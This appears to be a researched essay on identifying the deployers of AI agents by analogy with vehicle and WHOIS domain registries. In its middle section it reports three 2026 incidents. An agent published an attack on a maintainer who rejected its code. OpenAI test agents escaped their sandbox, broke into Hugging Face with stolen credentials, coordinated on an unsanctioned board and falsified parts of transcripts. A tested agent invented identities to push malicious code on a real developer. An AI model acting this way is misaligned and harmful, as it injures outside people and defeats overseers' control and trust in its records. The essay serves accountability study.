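# What domain, company and ship registries teach about identifying AI agents

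## How a registry ties an act to a person

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as sending messages or making purchases, with little step-by-step human direction. A registry is a maintained list that links identifiers, such as number plates or company numbers, to records about the people and organisations that hold them. States and private bodies have long kept registries of ships, companies and internet domain names, partly so that an outsider who knows only the identifier can find someone who can answer for what happened under it. Agents now raise the same need. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) observed that when an agent causes harm, investigators have to work out which system acted and under whose authority. The report considered it too early to tell whether any of the proposed identity schemes would work at scale.

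Suppose a company misconfigures an agent that watches its competitors' prices, and the agent sends a small shop's website so many requests that the site goes down. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar case. The shop can see the traffic, a network address and perhaps an account name, but none of these identifies the company. If the agent runs on a model hosted by a vendor such as OpenAI or Anthropic, the vendor has a log of each call to the model and the account behind it. But the vendor cannot see what the agent did to the shop, and neither the shop nor the vendor has a quick way to find the other's evidence.

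Chocron and colleagues concede that ordinary investigation, using platform records, payment trails and court orders, can close this gap in a single case. But they worry about volume, because every incident needs its own inquiry across several organisations and agents may cause incidents faster than anyone can investigate them. The problem is worse when the company runs a freely downloadable model on its own machines, because then no vendor has a log to search.

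### Developer, deployer, end user

The developer is the organisation that trained the model an agent runs on. The deployer is the person or organisation that starts the agent and has it act on their behalf. An end user is someone who uses an agent that someone else deployed, such as a traveller who asks an airline's booking agent to change a flight. The shop in the example wants to identify the deployer, which chose the task and can stop the agent.

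The meaning of "deployer" varies. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, took its definitions from American and Australian government standards, which define a deployer as an entity that builds AI systems into its products or services. Under that definition, when someone tells ChatGPT Agent to buy a sofa, OpenAI is the deployer and the buyer is only a user. A register of such deployers would list software firms, so a victim who consulted it would still not know who gave the instruction.

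Some products divide the work among more parties. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, describes HubSpot's Breeze, which lets a business assemble an agent by filling in templates. OpenAI supplies the model, HubSpot supplies the software around it, and the business sets the task and the triggers. HubSpot cannot foresee every use, and the business cannot inspect the model. The deployer is still fairly clearly the business that switched the agent on, but a court might find HubSpot or OpenAI legally at fault instead.

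### Identifiers and credentials

A car's number plate is an identifier, a string that picks out one entry in a registry. In Britain, the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency (DVLA) runs the registry, and the entry names the car's registered keeper. A credential, such as an ID card or a cryptographic key, proves the right to use an identifier. A plate on its own does not prove that right, since a thief can copy one and screw it onto another car.

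AI agents need both a registered name and a reliable way to prove which acts are theirs. A leak on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that went viral in early 2026, shows why. Each agent had an access token, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* describes as in effect its proof of identity. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* (2026) reports that the cloud security firm's researchers found about 1.5 million of these tokens in an exposed database. Anyone who held a token could post as its agent. Moltbook still listed every agent under its own name, but until the site fixed the flaw, a post under that name was poor evidence of who had written it.

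*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) pairs unique identifiers with credentials that are narrow in scope, expire and cannot be transferred between agents, in order to establish "which agent did what, on whose behalf, and with what authorisation". Flanagan (2026), writing after a meeting of the internet standards body IETF, points out in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that knowing which software made a request reveals very little about whether it had permission to make it.

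### The five links

A registry needs five things to connect a harmful act to someone who answers for it: coverage, binding, accuracy, access and reach.

Coverage is the share of relevant actors that are in the registry. A police officer can see that a car has no plates, but an unregistered agent may not be recognizable as an agent. Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the system is an AI for 21 of their 30 agents. Six presented themselves to websites as something like an ordinary Chrome browser, on home or local network addresses. Coverage for agents is therefore hard to achieve and hard to measure, because nobody can count the agents that are missing.

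Binding is whether a particular act can be tied to a particular registry entry. For cars, it depends on a witness reading the plate and on the plate being genuine. Only seven of the 30 agents in the index had published, stable identifying strings and IP address ranges that a website could check. ChatGPT Agent was the only one to attach a cryptographic signature to each request, which a website can verify against a public key. This is much better than an identifying string, which anyone can copy. But the signature ties the request only to a product that many people use, so someone still has to ask OpenAI which user was involved. Chocron and colleagues propose that an authorised investigator plant an odd phrase, such as a made-up reference code, in text the agent is about to read. The vendor then searches a few minutes of its logs for the phrase. This works only if the vendor cooperates and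 the agent is still active.

A registry entry is accurate if it names the person who is actually responsible. More than 93 per cent of British car keepers can be contacted and traced from the DVLA's record, according to *Vehicle Number Plates*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Lightwood, 2025). Most of the remaining cases involve vehicles in the motor trade, which may lawfully have no keeper. But the government's *Vehicle licensing statistics, United Kingdom* includes a warning that the keeper is not necessarily the person who uses the vehicle, especially in company fleets. The plate still identifies somebody who ought to know who was driving, which is often good enough. Perhaps that would be good enough for an agent registry too.

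Someone also has to be able to read the entry in time to use it, and this access conflicts with privacy. Flanagan gives the example of a person whose agent looks for a flight that suits a medical condition, costs less than a set sum and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. If services could link that agent's errands to one another and to its owner, they would learn much more than ordinary web tracking reveals. She notes that marking software as an agent need not identify its user. Number plates are one compromise. Everybody can see the identifier, but the agency keeps the keeper's name and releases it to the police and others with a good reason to ask.

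Reach is whether the person named can be made to answer for the act. Registries have the least control over this one. *How to Count AIs*, a law article (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), observes that the humans behind agents may live abroad, have no money or be dead. Even a perfect registry entry does not help hold such a deployer to account.

### The product of the five

The share of harmful acts that a registry traces to an answerable person is the product of the five links:

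traced share = coverage × binding × accuracy × access × reach

Each factor must be a share of the acts that passed the previous link. Accuracy, for example, is the share of acts with a correct entry among those that someone has already tied to an entry. With the factors defined this way, the formula is the chain rule of probability, so it holds even if the links depend on one another.

The numbers below are invented. They follow 1,000 harmful acts by agents through an imaginary registry.

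| Link | Question | Share that passes | Acts left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Is the deployer in the registry? | 0.8 | 800 |
| Binding | Does the act lead to one entry? | 0.8 | 640 |
| Accuracy | Does the entry name the true responsible person? | 0.7 | 448 |
| Access | Can a victim or investigator read it in time? | 0.5 | 224 |
| Reach | Can anyone make that person answer? | 0.6 | 134 |

Multiplying the five shares gives 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 ≈ 0.13. Although each share is at least half, about 87 per cent of the acts do not lead to a person.

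If better identity checks raise accuracy from 0.7 to 0.9, the traced share rises from 0.13 to 0.17. The same gain of 0.2 in access, the weakest link, raises it to 0.19. In general, raising a link from p to q multiplies the traced share by q/p, so an equal improvement helps most where the link is weakest. The other four links limit how much improving one can help, so even perfect accuracy would raise this registry's traced share only to 0.19.

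Stricter checks may also put some deployers off registering. Suppose the checks raise accuracy to 0.9 but coverage falls from 0.8 to 0.6. The product is then 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 ≈ 0.13, which cancels the gain, although a review of only the quality of the entries would still show an improvement.

Published figures usually describe all entries, but the formula needs a figure for the entries behind harmful acts. Suppose 95 of 100 registrants gave true names and cause one harmful act each, while the five who lied cause 19 each. The registry is 95 per cent accurate by entry but only 50 per cent accurate by harmful act, since each group causes 95 of the 190 acts. The DVLA's 93 per cent covers keepers in general, and the keepers of cars involved in hit-and-runs may well be harder to trace.

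### Why agents are harder to pick out than ships or firms

A ship has one hull and a company has a dated filing that creates it, but agents have no such natural unit. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with a story set in 2030, in which a householder lets an AI assistant speed up the home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself. Some of them consult another company's model, and a cluster of small, cheap agents probes nearby routers. Three months later the FBI calls because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. By then the small agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the build number in the log.

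They draw six difficulties from cases like this:

- A swarm of copies might count as one agent or as eighteen.
- Models from different companies can work as a team.
- An agent may carry on while its model, instructions and memory change piece by piece, until nothing of the original is left.
- Some agents exist for a few minutes and others for years.
- A copy may include only the model, or its instructions and whole conversation as well, and it is then unclear which copy is the original.
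- Observers have to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour, and two agents that behave alike may be pursuing different things.

Rapid deletion and mixed teams do a victim more practical harm than gradual replacement, because they destroy or scatter the evidence needed to tie an act to a person. Gradual replacement is mostly a puzzle about what an agent is, and a registry can avoid it by keeping the entry in the deployer's name. Engineers face a similar problem. Flanagan notes that existing internet standards have not been precise about whether an identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running instance of it, and that this vagueness is harder to ignore when an agent starts a subagent.

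A ban or bad reputation that attaches only to an agent's identifier will hardly trouble a deployer who can get a new identifier in seconds. Moltbook claimed 1.5 million registered agents, but Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners in the database, or about 88 agents per person. The site didn't limit the rate of registration, so a few lines of code could have added millions more, and it had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI at all. These accounts, all on one very new website, are weak evidence of how many agents were actually running, but they do show how easy it is to create entries when registration requires nothing scarce. Arbel and colleagues say that starting a new instance of a model is "millions of times easier" than stealing a human identity or manufacturing a corporate one. That is more a figure of speech than a measurement, but starting an instance is surely easier.

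Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which ties an agent's act to a human, from "thick" identity, which tells agents apart as lasting units with coherent goals of their own. They want both, and propose to supply them through an "algorithmic corporation" that humans would own and AI agents would run. On their reading, the earlier "IDs for AI Systems" framework could supply only thin identity. The five links measure thin identity, and much of the counting problem doesn't matter for that purpose. If one deployer started all eighteen copies, the victim doesn't need to know which of them sent the request. The problem returns when agents of several deployers have worked on the same task, as may have happened in the story of the home network.

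## Finding the deployer in three AI agent incidents of 2026

In February 2026 an AI agent published a personal attack on a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code. In July a large group of agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Later that month other agents invented online identities and pressed a software developer to accept malicious code. None of the victims had a register where they could look up the agents, and in all three cases the deployers themselves supplied most of what anyone learned about them.

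### An anonymous operator at matplotlib

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. An AI agent that went by the name MJ Rathbun offered the project a small speed improvement through crabby-rathbun, an account on the code-hosting site GitHub, and Shambaugh declined it. The agent then published a 1,100-word blog post attacking him, as he recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on his blog.

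Shambaugh could see the account, the agent's blog and its public activity on GitHub. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that the account's profile had a suspicious run of crab and lobster emoji. These suggested OpenClaw, a program people use to run agents on their own machines, which narrowed the search to everyone who had installed it.

Six days after the attack, the operator came forward in a post on the agent's blog and described the project as a social experiment. Access to the blog is decent evidence of control over the agent, so the post linked the attack to one particular operator. But the operator gave no name and appears to have stayed anonymous. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also describes the person as anonymous.

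Several companies probably knew more. GitHub would have had sign-up and login details, and the model providers may have had payment records. The operator claimed to have switched between models from several providers so that no one company could see everything the agent did. That would make it harder to reconstruct the agent's actions, but it matters less for finding the operator, since a billing address from one provider would be enough. An outsider would first have to guess which providers to ask.

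Shambaugh did not pursue the operator's identity further. He found clues to the operator's location and demographic group but kept them to himself because he thought a witch hunt would do no good. He asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to keep the account as a public record. The case is therefore poor evidence that the operator was untraceable. A court order to GitHub might well have produced a name, but a volunteer has little reason to pay for one because of a blog post.

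Anonymity also left it unclear who was at fault. Shambaugh estimated a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote the post without instruction or approval, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a human posing as an agent wrote it. He had to rely on indirect signs, such as 59 hours of continuous activity and differences in spelling and punctuation between the operator's post and the agent's. The operator's messages to the agent would have settled most of this, but Shambaugh had no logs beyond the GitHub activity and could not verify what the operator chose to publish.

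*The STEM hero at the front lines of the AI revolution*, in Actuarial Review, suggested, as a question, that if agents began writing the magazine's articles or sitting actuarial exams, the actuarial profession would probably identify and discipline their creators. Actuaries qualify through years of exams, so the profession knows who its members are and can take away their qualification. An open-source project, by contrast, accepts proposals from strangers and can do little more than close an account.

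### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, described an intrusion by an autonomous agent system. The company had more than 17,000 recorded events and could reconstruct in detail what the intruder had reached. But it did not know which model the agents used, or whether it was a commercial service or a free download. The company reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

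Part of this evidence came from a third party's machine that the agents had worked through. Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from it while stopping the intrusion, according to the company's later timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Few victims could expect to obtain an intruder's own logs, and even with these logs, Hugging Face could not publicly name anyone on 16 July.

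The other half of the evidence was at OpenAI, whose agents had escaped from an internal test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. The technical report that OpenAI published in August sets out how the two halves met:

- On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring alert led OpenAI's staff to odd behaviour in an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.
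- On 17 July, having learned of the intrusion, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.
- On 19 July a new alert set off an internal investigation, which at first seemed unrelated to Hugging Face.
- On 20 July OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files in an outside storage account and got in touch again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in. It had also come across the same storage account, and the hostname of an OpenAI server, in its own investigation.

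OpenAI (2026) publicly attributed the break-in to its models on 21 July. Identification took about nine days from the start of the intrusion into Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, and it was partly luck. Willison (2026) noted in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. If Hugging Face had already found the hostname by 17 July, one more question in that day's exchange might have identified OpenAI three days sooner.

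Platform account records would have led an investigator to the wrong people. The agents used credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet. They worked through a machine running an application that belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal, and the storage account belonged to another stranger. As with a copied number plate, the records would have been accurate, but the registered holders' only connection to the break-in was lax security.

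OpenAI's logs could show what the agents did as well as which company was responsible. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts of agent runs. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

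Telling these agents apart was harder than tracing them all to OpenAI. Until early July, many of OpenAI's research runs shared one credential for an internal software store, so its use did not identify a particular agent. On the message board, the agents used names they chose themselves. METR's investigators at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

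The investigators found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale, and the data missed a small fraction of the relevant activity. These flaws don't cast doubt on OpenAI's responsibility, but they would matter more if a court had to decide which of several deployers' agents took a particular step, as in the earlier story of the hacked home network.

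Another weakness of such logs is that the company with the most to lose controls them. OpenAI could redact non-public information from METR's report, though METR stated that, except where it said so in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. That is reassuring, but the investigation depended on OpenAI's willingness to invite outsiders in.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. He accuses them of breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law and creating a public nuisance, which is an interference with rights a community shares. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state seeks court orders to change OpenAI's practices, surrender of profits from the alleged violations, restitution, and penalties of $2,500 per violation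 by each defendant.

Both sides agree that OpenAI was the deployer, since the company named itself almost four months before the suit. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the state had singled the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. The parties dispute whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate and whether it misled the public about them. Knowing the deployer made the suit possible, but the court still has to decide whether OpenAI is liable.

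The suit is also an imperfect test of whether a victim can get redress, because the plaintiff is the state, which mainly wants to change OpenAI's conduct. The fixed penalties could be small. If a court counted one violation per defendant for each of 80 incidents, the penalties would total 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000. A court might count violations quite differently, and the orders and the surrender of profits could cost OpenAI far more.

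Schneier asked why prosecutors had not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. One reader of his blog replied that intent would be hard to prove because the episode looked more like recklessness. A register of agents would not remove that difficulty, because identifying the organisation that started an agent does not establish what its staff intended or should have foreseen.

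The complaint also bears on how far to rely on companies to report their own incidents. The state alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial or harmed no outsider. But Bonta's office had subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September, using a power that ordinary victims lack.

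### Invented identities in a British government test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was the deployer in the third incident. Between 25 and 28 July it ran 122 trials of seven models in simulated company networks. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the trials, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent created fake identities and pressed a real developer to accept malicious code.

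The developer received messages under the names of people who did not exist. The site's account records would have shown the same false names, although login data might have helped identify the deployer. AISI had much better information because it had launched every trial itself, so it could assign each action to a trial and a model. According to the *Incident Report*, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July and traced them to agents under test. Assigning the actions took at most a few days from the first action, and the incident was public by 4 August.

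AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), had not told them to stay off it. It had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Yet the iTnews headline names Anthropic, the developer, rather than AISI, the deployer. Both had some responsibility for what happened, but AISI chose the settings.

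AISI answered for the incident by disclosing its role and explaining what it was doing in response. Anthropic said it would work with the institute and make its own inquiry. The deployer's identity was no longer in question by October, when AISI published a follow-up study on why Mythos 5 had behaved this way.

### Where the evidence came from

The deployer's own logs were the best evidence in July, and a confession was the best available in February.

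| Source | matplotlib | Hugging Face | AISI test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs of the deployer or model provider | Split among several firms; never public | OpenAI's files supplied half of the match | AISI's records identified trial and model |
| Platform account records | A pseudonym in public view | Led to uninvolved account holders | Invented people |
| Victim's forensics | Clues that Shambaugh withheld | Detailed record of acts; other half of the match | No published role |
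| Voluntary disclosure | After six days, without a name | The day after the match | Within about a week of detection |

OpenAI and AISI had security teams watching their own systems and reputations to protect. The matplotlib operator had neither, as far as anyone knows, and many deployers will be more like that operator than like OpenAI. Deployers also come forward less often than these three cases suggest, because an incident is much less likely to become known as an agent incident if the deployer keeps quiet.

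Better logging would help with some of this. METR has urged AI companies to record such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate or at least review the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A victim would still need to know which company to ask. Hugging Face had thousands of events to show, but on 16 July it did not know that OpenAI was the company to contact.

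### What an agent ID would have added

An agent ID is an identifier that an agent presents to the sites it deals with, ideally along with a credential. Of the three incidents, it would have helped least at Hugging Face, because agents already using other people's credentials would have been unlikely to present their own. OpenAI could have tried to add an ID to all traffic leaving its network, outside the agents' control, but the agents had got around its network controls and were acting through a stranger's machine. The hostname found in Hugging Face's investigation did more to identify OpenAI than an ID scheme that relied on agents to comply would have done.

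In the AISI test, the agent posed as several people. Asking only agents for an ID would not have identified it, so the site would have had to check every new account, including those of real volunteers. If the developer had issued the ID, it would have led first to Anthropic, and the victim would then have needed Anthropic to say which customer was running the model. AISI disclosed its role so quickly that identifying the agent this way might have saved a few days at most.

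An ID could have made a real difference only in the matplotlib case. The agent was open about being an agent, and its operator wanted it to contribute to open-source projects. If GitHub had required a verified deployer behind every agent account, the operator would have had to register, give up the experiment or pass the agent off as a person. The ID would have had to name the operator, because Shambaugh already suspected that the software was OpenClaw, and the models kept changing. But the name could have been kept private, as it is with number plates. Releasing it only to someone with a legal claim would also have avoided the witch hunt that Shambaugh feared.

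## Domain names: open contact records and their redaction

The DVLA releases a driver's name only to someone who shows a good reason to have it. By contrast, until 2018 anyone could look up the contact details that the holder of an internet domain such as example.com had given. Since then, the companies that sell domains have withheld most of these details, and a victim has had to ask for them. The change took effect within weeks, so researchers have been able to study the same registry before and after it.

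### Registries, registrars and WHOIS

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a nonprofit, oversees the domain name system. It creates generic endings such as .com and .org and delegates each one to a registry, which keeps the list of names under that ending. Verisign, for example, runs .com. Registries leave the selling to registrars such as GoDaddy, and the buyer of a name is called the registrant. National endings such as .de have their own rules.

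ICANN required registrars to collect registrants' contact details and publish them through a free lookup service called WHOIS. A lookup showed the registrant's name, postal address, email address and phone number, as Krebs on Security (2018) explained shortly before redaction began. WHOIS never had a central database. *From WHOIS to WHOWAS* (Lu, Liu et al., 2021) reports that thousands of registries and registrars ran their own servers in inconsistent formats, and that for .com and .net only the registrar held the contact details.

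Registrants who did not want their contact details published could use a privacy or proxy service. A privacy service leaves the registrant's name in the record but substitutes its own contact details. A proxy service registers the domain in its own name and licenses it to the customer. A lookup of a proxy-registered domain may therefore return a complete and correct record that does not identify who uses the domain.

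### Why registrars rarely checked

Registrants typed in their own contact details, and nobody asked them for proof. The *Study of the Accuracy of WHOIS Registrant Contact Information* (2010), which NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, carried out for ICANN, explains why registrars had little reason to ask. Checks cost money, so a registrar that made them would have to charge higher fees and would lose business to competitors that didn't. Matching a registrant's name to the credit card that paid for the domain would have helped, but NORC thought registrars were unlikely to repeat even this at each renewal, because domains were so cheap.

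Registrants had little reason to be careful either. More than 20 per cent of those NORC interviewed had never heard of WHOIS, and one had entered the address of the person whose computer she was using. A registrant with outdated details risked only being asked to update them, under threat of having the domain suspended. ICANN's *WHOIS Accuracy Study*, a set of slides on NORC's findings, lists the low risk of detection among the barriers to accuracy.

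Even when false records were found, they were not always corrected. In 2005 the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported a batch to ICANN, and 33 stayed uncorrected. ICANN has never required the identity checks that Denmark and China make compulsory for their national domains.

### How accurate the open records were

NORC drew 1,419 domains from the five largest generic endings, with registrants in 16 countries, and put each record through three tests:

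- Could the post office deliver to the address?
- Did an independent source, such as a phone book, link the name to the address?
- Did the registrant, once reached, acknowledge the domain and confirm the details?

For the third test, interviewers used phone numbers they had found themselves, because a number in the record might have belonged to an impostor.

Only 23 per cent of records passed all three tests in full. The share rose to 46 per cent when NORC allowed small errors and accepted registrants it could find, even if it had no independent link between their name and address. About 8 per cent failed every test.

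The strict figure understates how good the records were. For another 25 per cent of domains, the address was deliverable and NORC had linked the registrant to it or located them, but never got an interview. Most of these people were probably busy or disliked surveys. If nearly all of them were genuine, up to about 71 per cent of records could have led an investigator to the named registrant.

The named registrant was sometimes a proxy. Domains registered through privacy and proxy services had the highest share of accurate records in the study, because these services have no motive to hide their own addresses. A registry could therefore become more accurate by the study's measure while fewer of its entries named the person using the domain.

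ICANN's later measurements had a similar weakness. In 2012 a review team asked ICANN to halve the number of unreachable registrations within a year and halve it again the year after (TheDomains, *ICANN Publishes Draft Final Report on WHOIS Policy*, 2012). ICANN then hired NORC to design a regular accuracy check. The pilot (OnlineDomain, *WHOIS Accuracy Rates Improving Under 2013 RAA But At What Cost?*, 2014) tested whether postal addresses, email addresses and phone numbers had the right format and worked, so a fraudster's throwaway mailbox would pass.

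*A Study of Whois Privacy and Proxy Service Abuse* (Clayton and Mansfield, 2014) looked separately at domains that had done harm, unlike the two exercises above. Clayton and Mansfield collected tens of thousands of domains, sorted them by use, and counted how many used a privacy or proxy service. For most groups, a contractor then phoned a sample of the remaining registrants, 1,453 in all. Clayton and Mansfield classed a registrant as impossible to reach if the domain used a privacy or proxy service, the record had no plausible phone number, the number did not connect, or the person who answered denied registering the domain.

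| Use of the domain | Behind a privacy or proxy service | Impossible to reach by phone |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed pharmacies | 8.8% | 24.2% |
| Banks | 28.2% | 44.6% |
| Adult websites | 44.2% | 55.1% |
| Phishing (domains bought for the purpose) | 31.2% | 92.5% |
| Advance-fee fraud | 46.5% | 88.9% |
| Unlicensed pharmacies | 54.8% | 91.8% |

Criminal groups varied considerably in how often they used proxies, but in every group the contractor phoned, about nine in ten criminals could not be reached. Those without a proxy mostly gave false or useless details. The other tenth were not necessarily reachable either, since many calls went unanswered. Open records were thus far less accurate for harmful domains than for domains in general, so accuracy was lower when measured by harmful act than when measured by entry.

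Clayton and Mansfield concluded that abolishing privacy and proxy services would expose many lawful registrants, while criminals could switch to false details. CircleID's *Proxy Privacy User Higher for Illicit Domains* (2011) supports them, citing a study in which the anti-spam group KnujOn found false details behind more than 100 illicit pharmacy domains that had lost their privacy service after complaints.

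### What investigators did with false records

Even if criminals' entries were mostly false, WHOIS could still help investigators take down a website, mainly when a criminal had broken into somebody else's site and the owner needed a warning. In other cases they often didn't need it. Clayton and Mansfield point out that the usual first step is to find the hosting company through a separate register of network addresses.

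False records were useful in two other ways. An obviously false entry strengthened the argument for suspending a domain. People who invent many identities also tend to reuse details, so a shared phone number or an odd spelling could connect hundreds of domains to one operation. Some criminals had used their real names early in their careers, so an investigator could identify them by linking a false entry to one of those old registrations, provided that both were open to view.

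### The redaction of May 2018

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018, with fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's global revenue. Publishing a private person's home address was hard to reconcile with the law, so ICANN issued an emergency rule, the Temporary Specification, on 17 May. Registrars still had to collect the same details, but they had to withhold the name, street address and phone number of anyone the GDPR protected. They also had to replace the email address with a web form or an anonymised address that forwarded messages. The rule let them withhold everyone else's details too.

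Lu and colleagues measured the response with 1.2 billion WHOIS records, covering 267 million domains, from January 2018 to December 2019. Registrars used different wording for withheld fields, so a keyword search would have missed many. Redacted records from one company look almost alike, whereas real contact details vary, so the researchers used a program to group similar records and count those that fitted no group. If these stayed below 5 per cent for most of 2019, they classed the company as fully compliant.

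Of 143 large registries and registrars, 124 met that standard. At least 80 of them also redacted records of registrants outside Europe, although European registrants held only about 12 per cent of the domains. A large registrar told the researchers that it was easier to treat all customers alike than to work out in one week whom the law covered.

Aaron, Chapin and colleagues (2021), in *WHOIS Contact Data Availability and Registrant Classification Study*, examined a sample of 3,000 generic domains for the consultancy Interisle. The share of domains with a visible registrant fell from 75.7 per cent before the change to 13.5 per cent by late 2020. Registrars had redacted 57.3 per cent of records, and privacy or proxy services covered the other 29.2 per cent.

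Aaron and colleagues estimated that the GDPR required redaction for only about 11.5 per cent of domains, a fifth of the number actually redacted. This estimate is shaky because they could not identify who controlled about half of all domains, and because some company records contain employees' names, which the law may protect. Facebook, Microsoft and the data seller DomainTools, which all had an interest in open records, were among the study's funders but had no say in its design or findings. Independent evidence from Lu and colleagues also points to a great deal of unnecessary redaction, even if the true ratio of redacted domains to those requiring redaction is well below five.

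Some of the displayed registrant names were false, and Aaron and colleagues did not check which ones were real. The public therefore lost fewer real names than the fall in visible registrants from 75.7 to 13.5 per cent suggests, and very few of the real names it lost belonged to criminals.

### Did the redaction help criminals?

Security investigators were unhappy with the change. The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG) and M3AAWG, an industry group that fights spam and malware, surveyed WHOIS users in 2018 and 2021. Their *ICANN GDPR and WHOIS Users Survey* (2021) called for a working system that gave accredited users access and suited cybersecurity professionals. APWG's *EU GDPR Compliance Implementation Creates Adverse Consequences for Cyber Investigations* argued that ICANN's policy had harmed investigations of cybercrime, terrorism and political influence campaigns.

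Such surveys are decent evidence that investigators' work became harder, because the respondents did that work, but weaker evidence that crime increased. People who had lost a useful tool were the most likely to answer, and both groups were campaigning to get that tool back.

Lu and colleagues found 51 papers at leading security and measurement conferences since 2005 that had used WHOIS data, and 35 of these relied on fields that registrars now redact. Many used those fields to group domains by owner, which doesn't work when thousands of records all read "redacted for privacy". Lu and colleagues suggested replacing each field with a scrambled code that shows how similar two entries are without revealing either. This would restore some of the lost links, though it might also let strangers work out which domains belong to the same person.

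Flat spam figures after May 2018 would be weak evidence that redaction did not hurt investigators. Defenders of redaction can argue that spam should have surged if open records had been holding spammers back. But about nine in ten criminal registrants were already out of reach, so redaction gave them little new cover and no strong reason to send more. Spam volume also depends on mail filters and on how many hijacked machines are sending it. An investigation could take a month longer without changing the amount of spam.

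Data on abusive domains are also inconclusive. DNSRF's *Privacy/Proxy Services* reports that registrant details were not directly available for 88 per cent of domains on abuse blocklists. Aaron and colleagues found a similar figure, 86.5 per cent, for domains in general, so a hidden registrant is no longer much of a warning sign. Interisle's *Malicious Actors Accounted for 10-20% of New Domain Name Registrations in 2025* shows that abuse is common, but one year's figure cannot show whether redaction increased it. Interisle also found that some registrars had grown without attracting unusual levels of abuse, which suggests that a registrar's practices matter a good deal.

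On this evidence, the redaction probably slowed investigations and made groups of related domains harder to find. There is little sign that it caused a large increase in crime.

### The case for withholding the details

Under open WHOIS, anyone who wanted a personal website had to publish a home address or find a way around the rule. NORC compared the system to a telephone directory with no option to be unlisted. Fraud investigators could look up these records, but so could stalkers and governments looking for dissidents. Clayton and Mansfield mention registrants who feared real-world consequences for radical opinions they had expressed online.

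Marketers and scammers could read the contact details too. In work originally done for ICANN, Leontiadis and Christin (2014) estimated that misuse of the published details affected 44 per cent of registrants. Clayton and Mansfield call this figure rather speculative because few people answered the surveys behind it. But there were about 100 million generic domains when NORC drew its sample, so even a much lower rate would mean that misuse affected millions of people.

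Privacy can also improve a registry's data. NORC's interviewers could still reach some registrants who had given partial or obscured details only because they did not want strangers to see them. NORC presumed that customers of privacy services gave the service good information, or at least a valid credit card, since only the service would see it. That is plausible for ordinary customers, but the pharmacies KnujOn described show that it does not hold for criminals, whose details would need checking whether or not the public could see them.

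### Asking a registrar for the details

Registrars still held the records after May 2018, so a victim could write to one and ask for them, but most early requests failed. In figures published by CircleID (2021), registrars denied 55 per cent of brand owners' requests about potentially abusive domains and left another 43 per cent unanswered. Lu and colleagues cite a separate survey in which registrars and registries turned down over 70 per cent of requests, for reasons such as the lack of a court order.

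In November 2023 ICANN opened the Registration Data Request Service (RDRS) as a two-year pilot. It provides one standard form for requesting redacted contact data and forwards each request to the registrar that sold the domain, which decides whether to disclose the data. Registrars could choose whether to take part.

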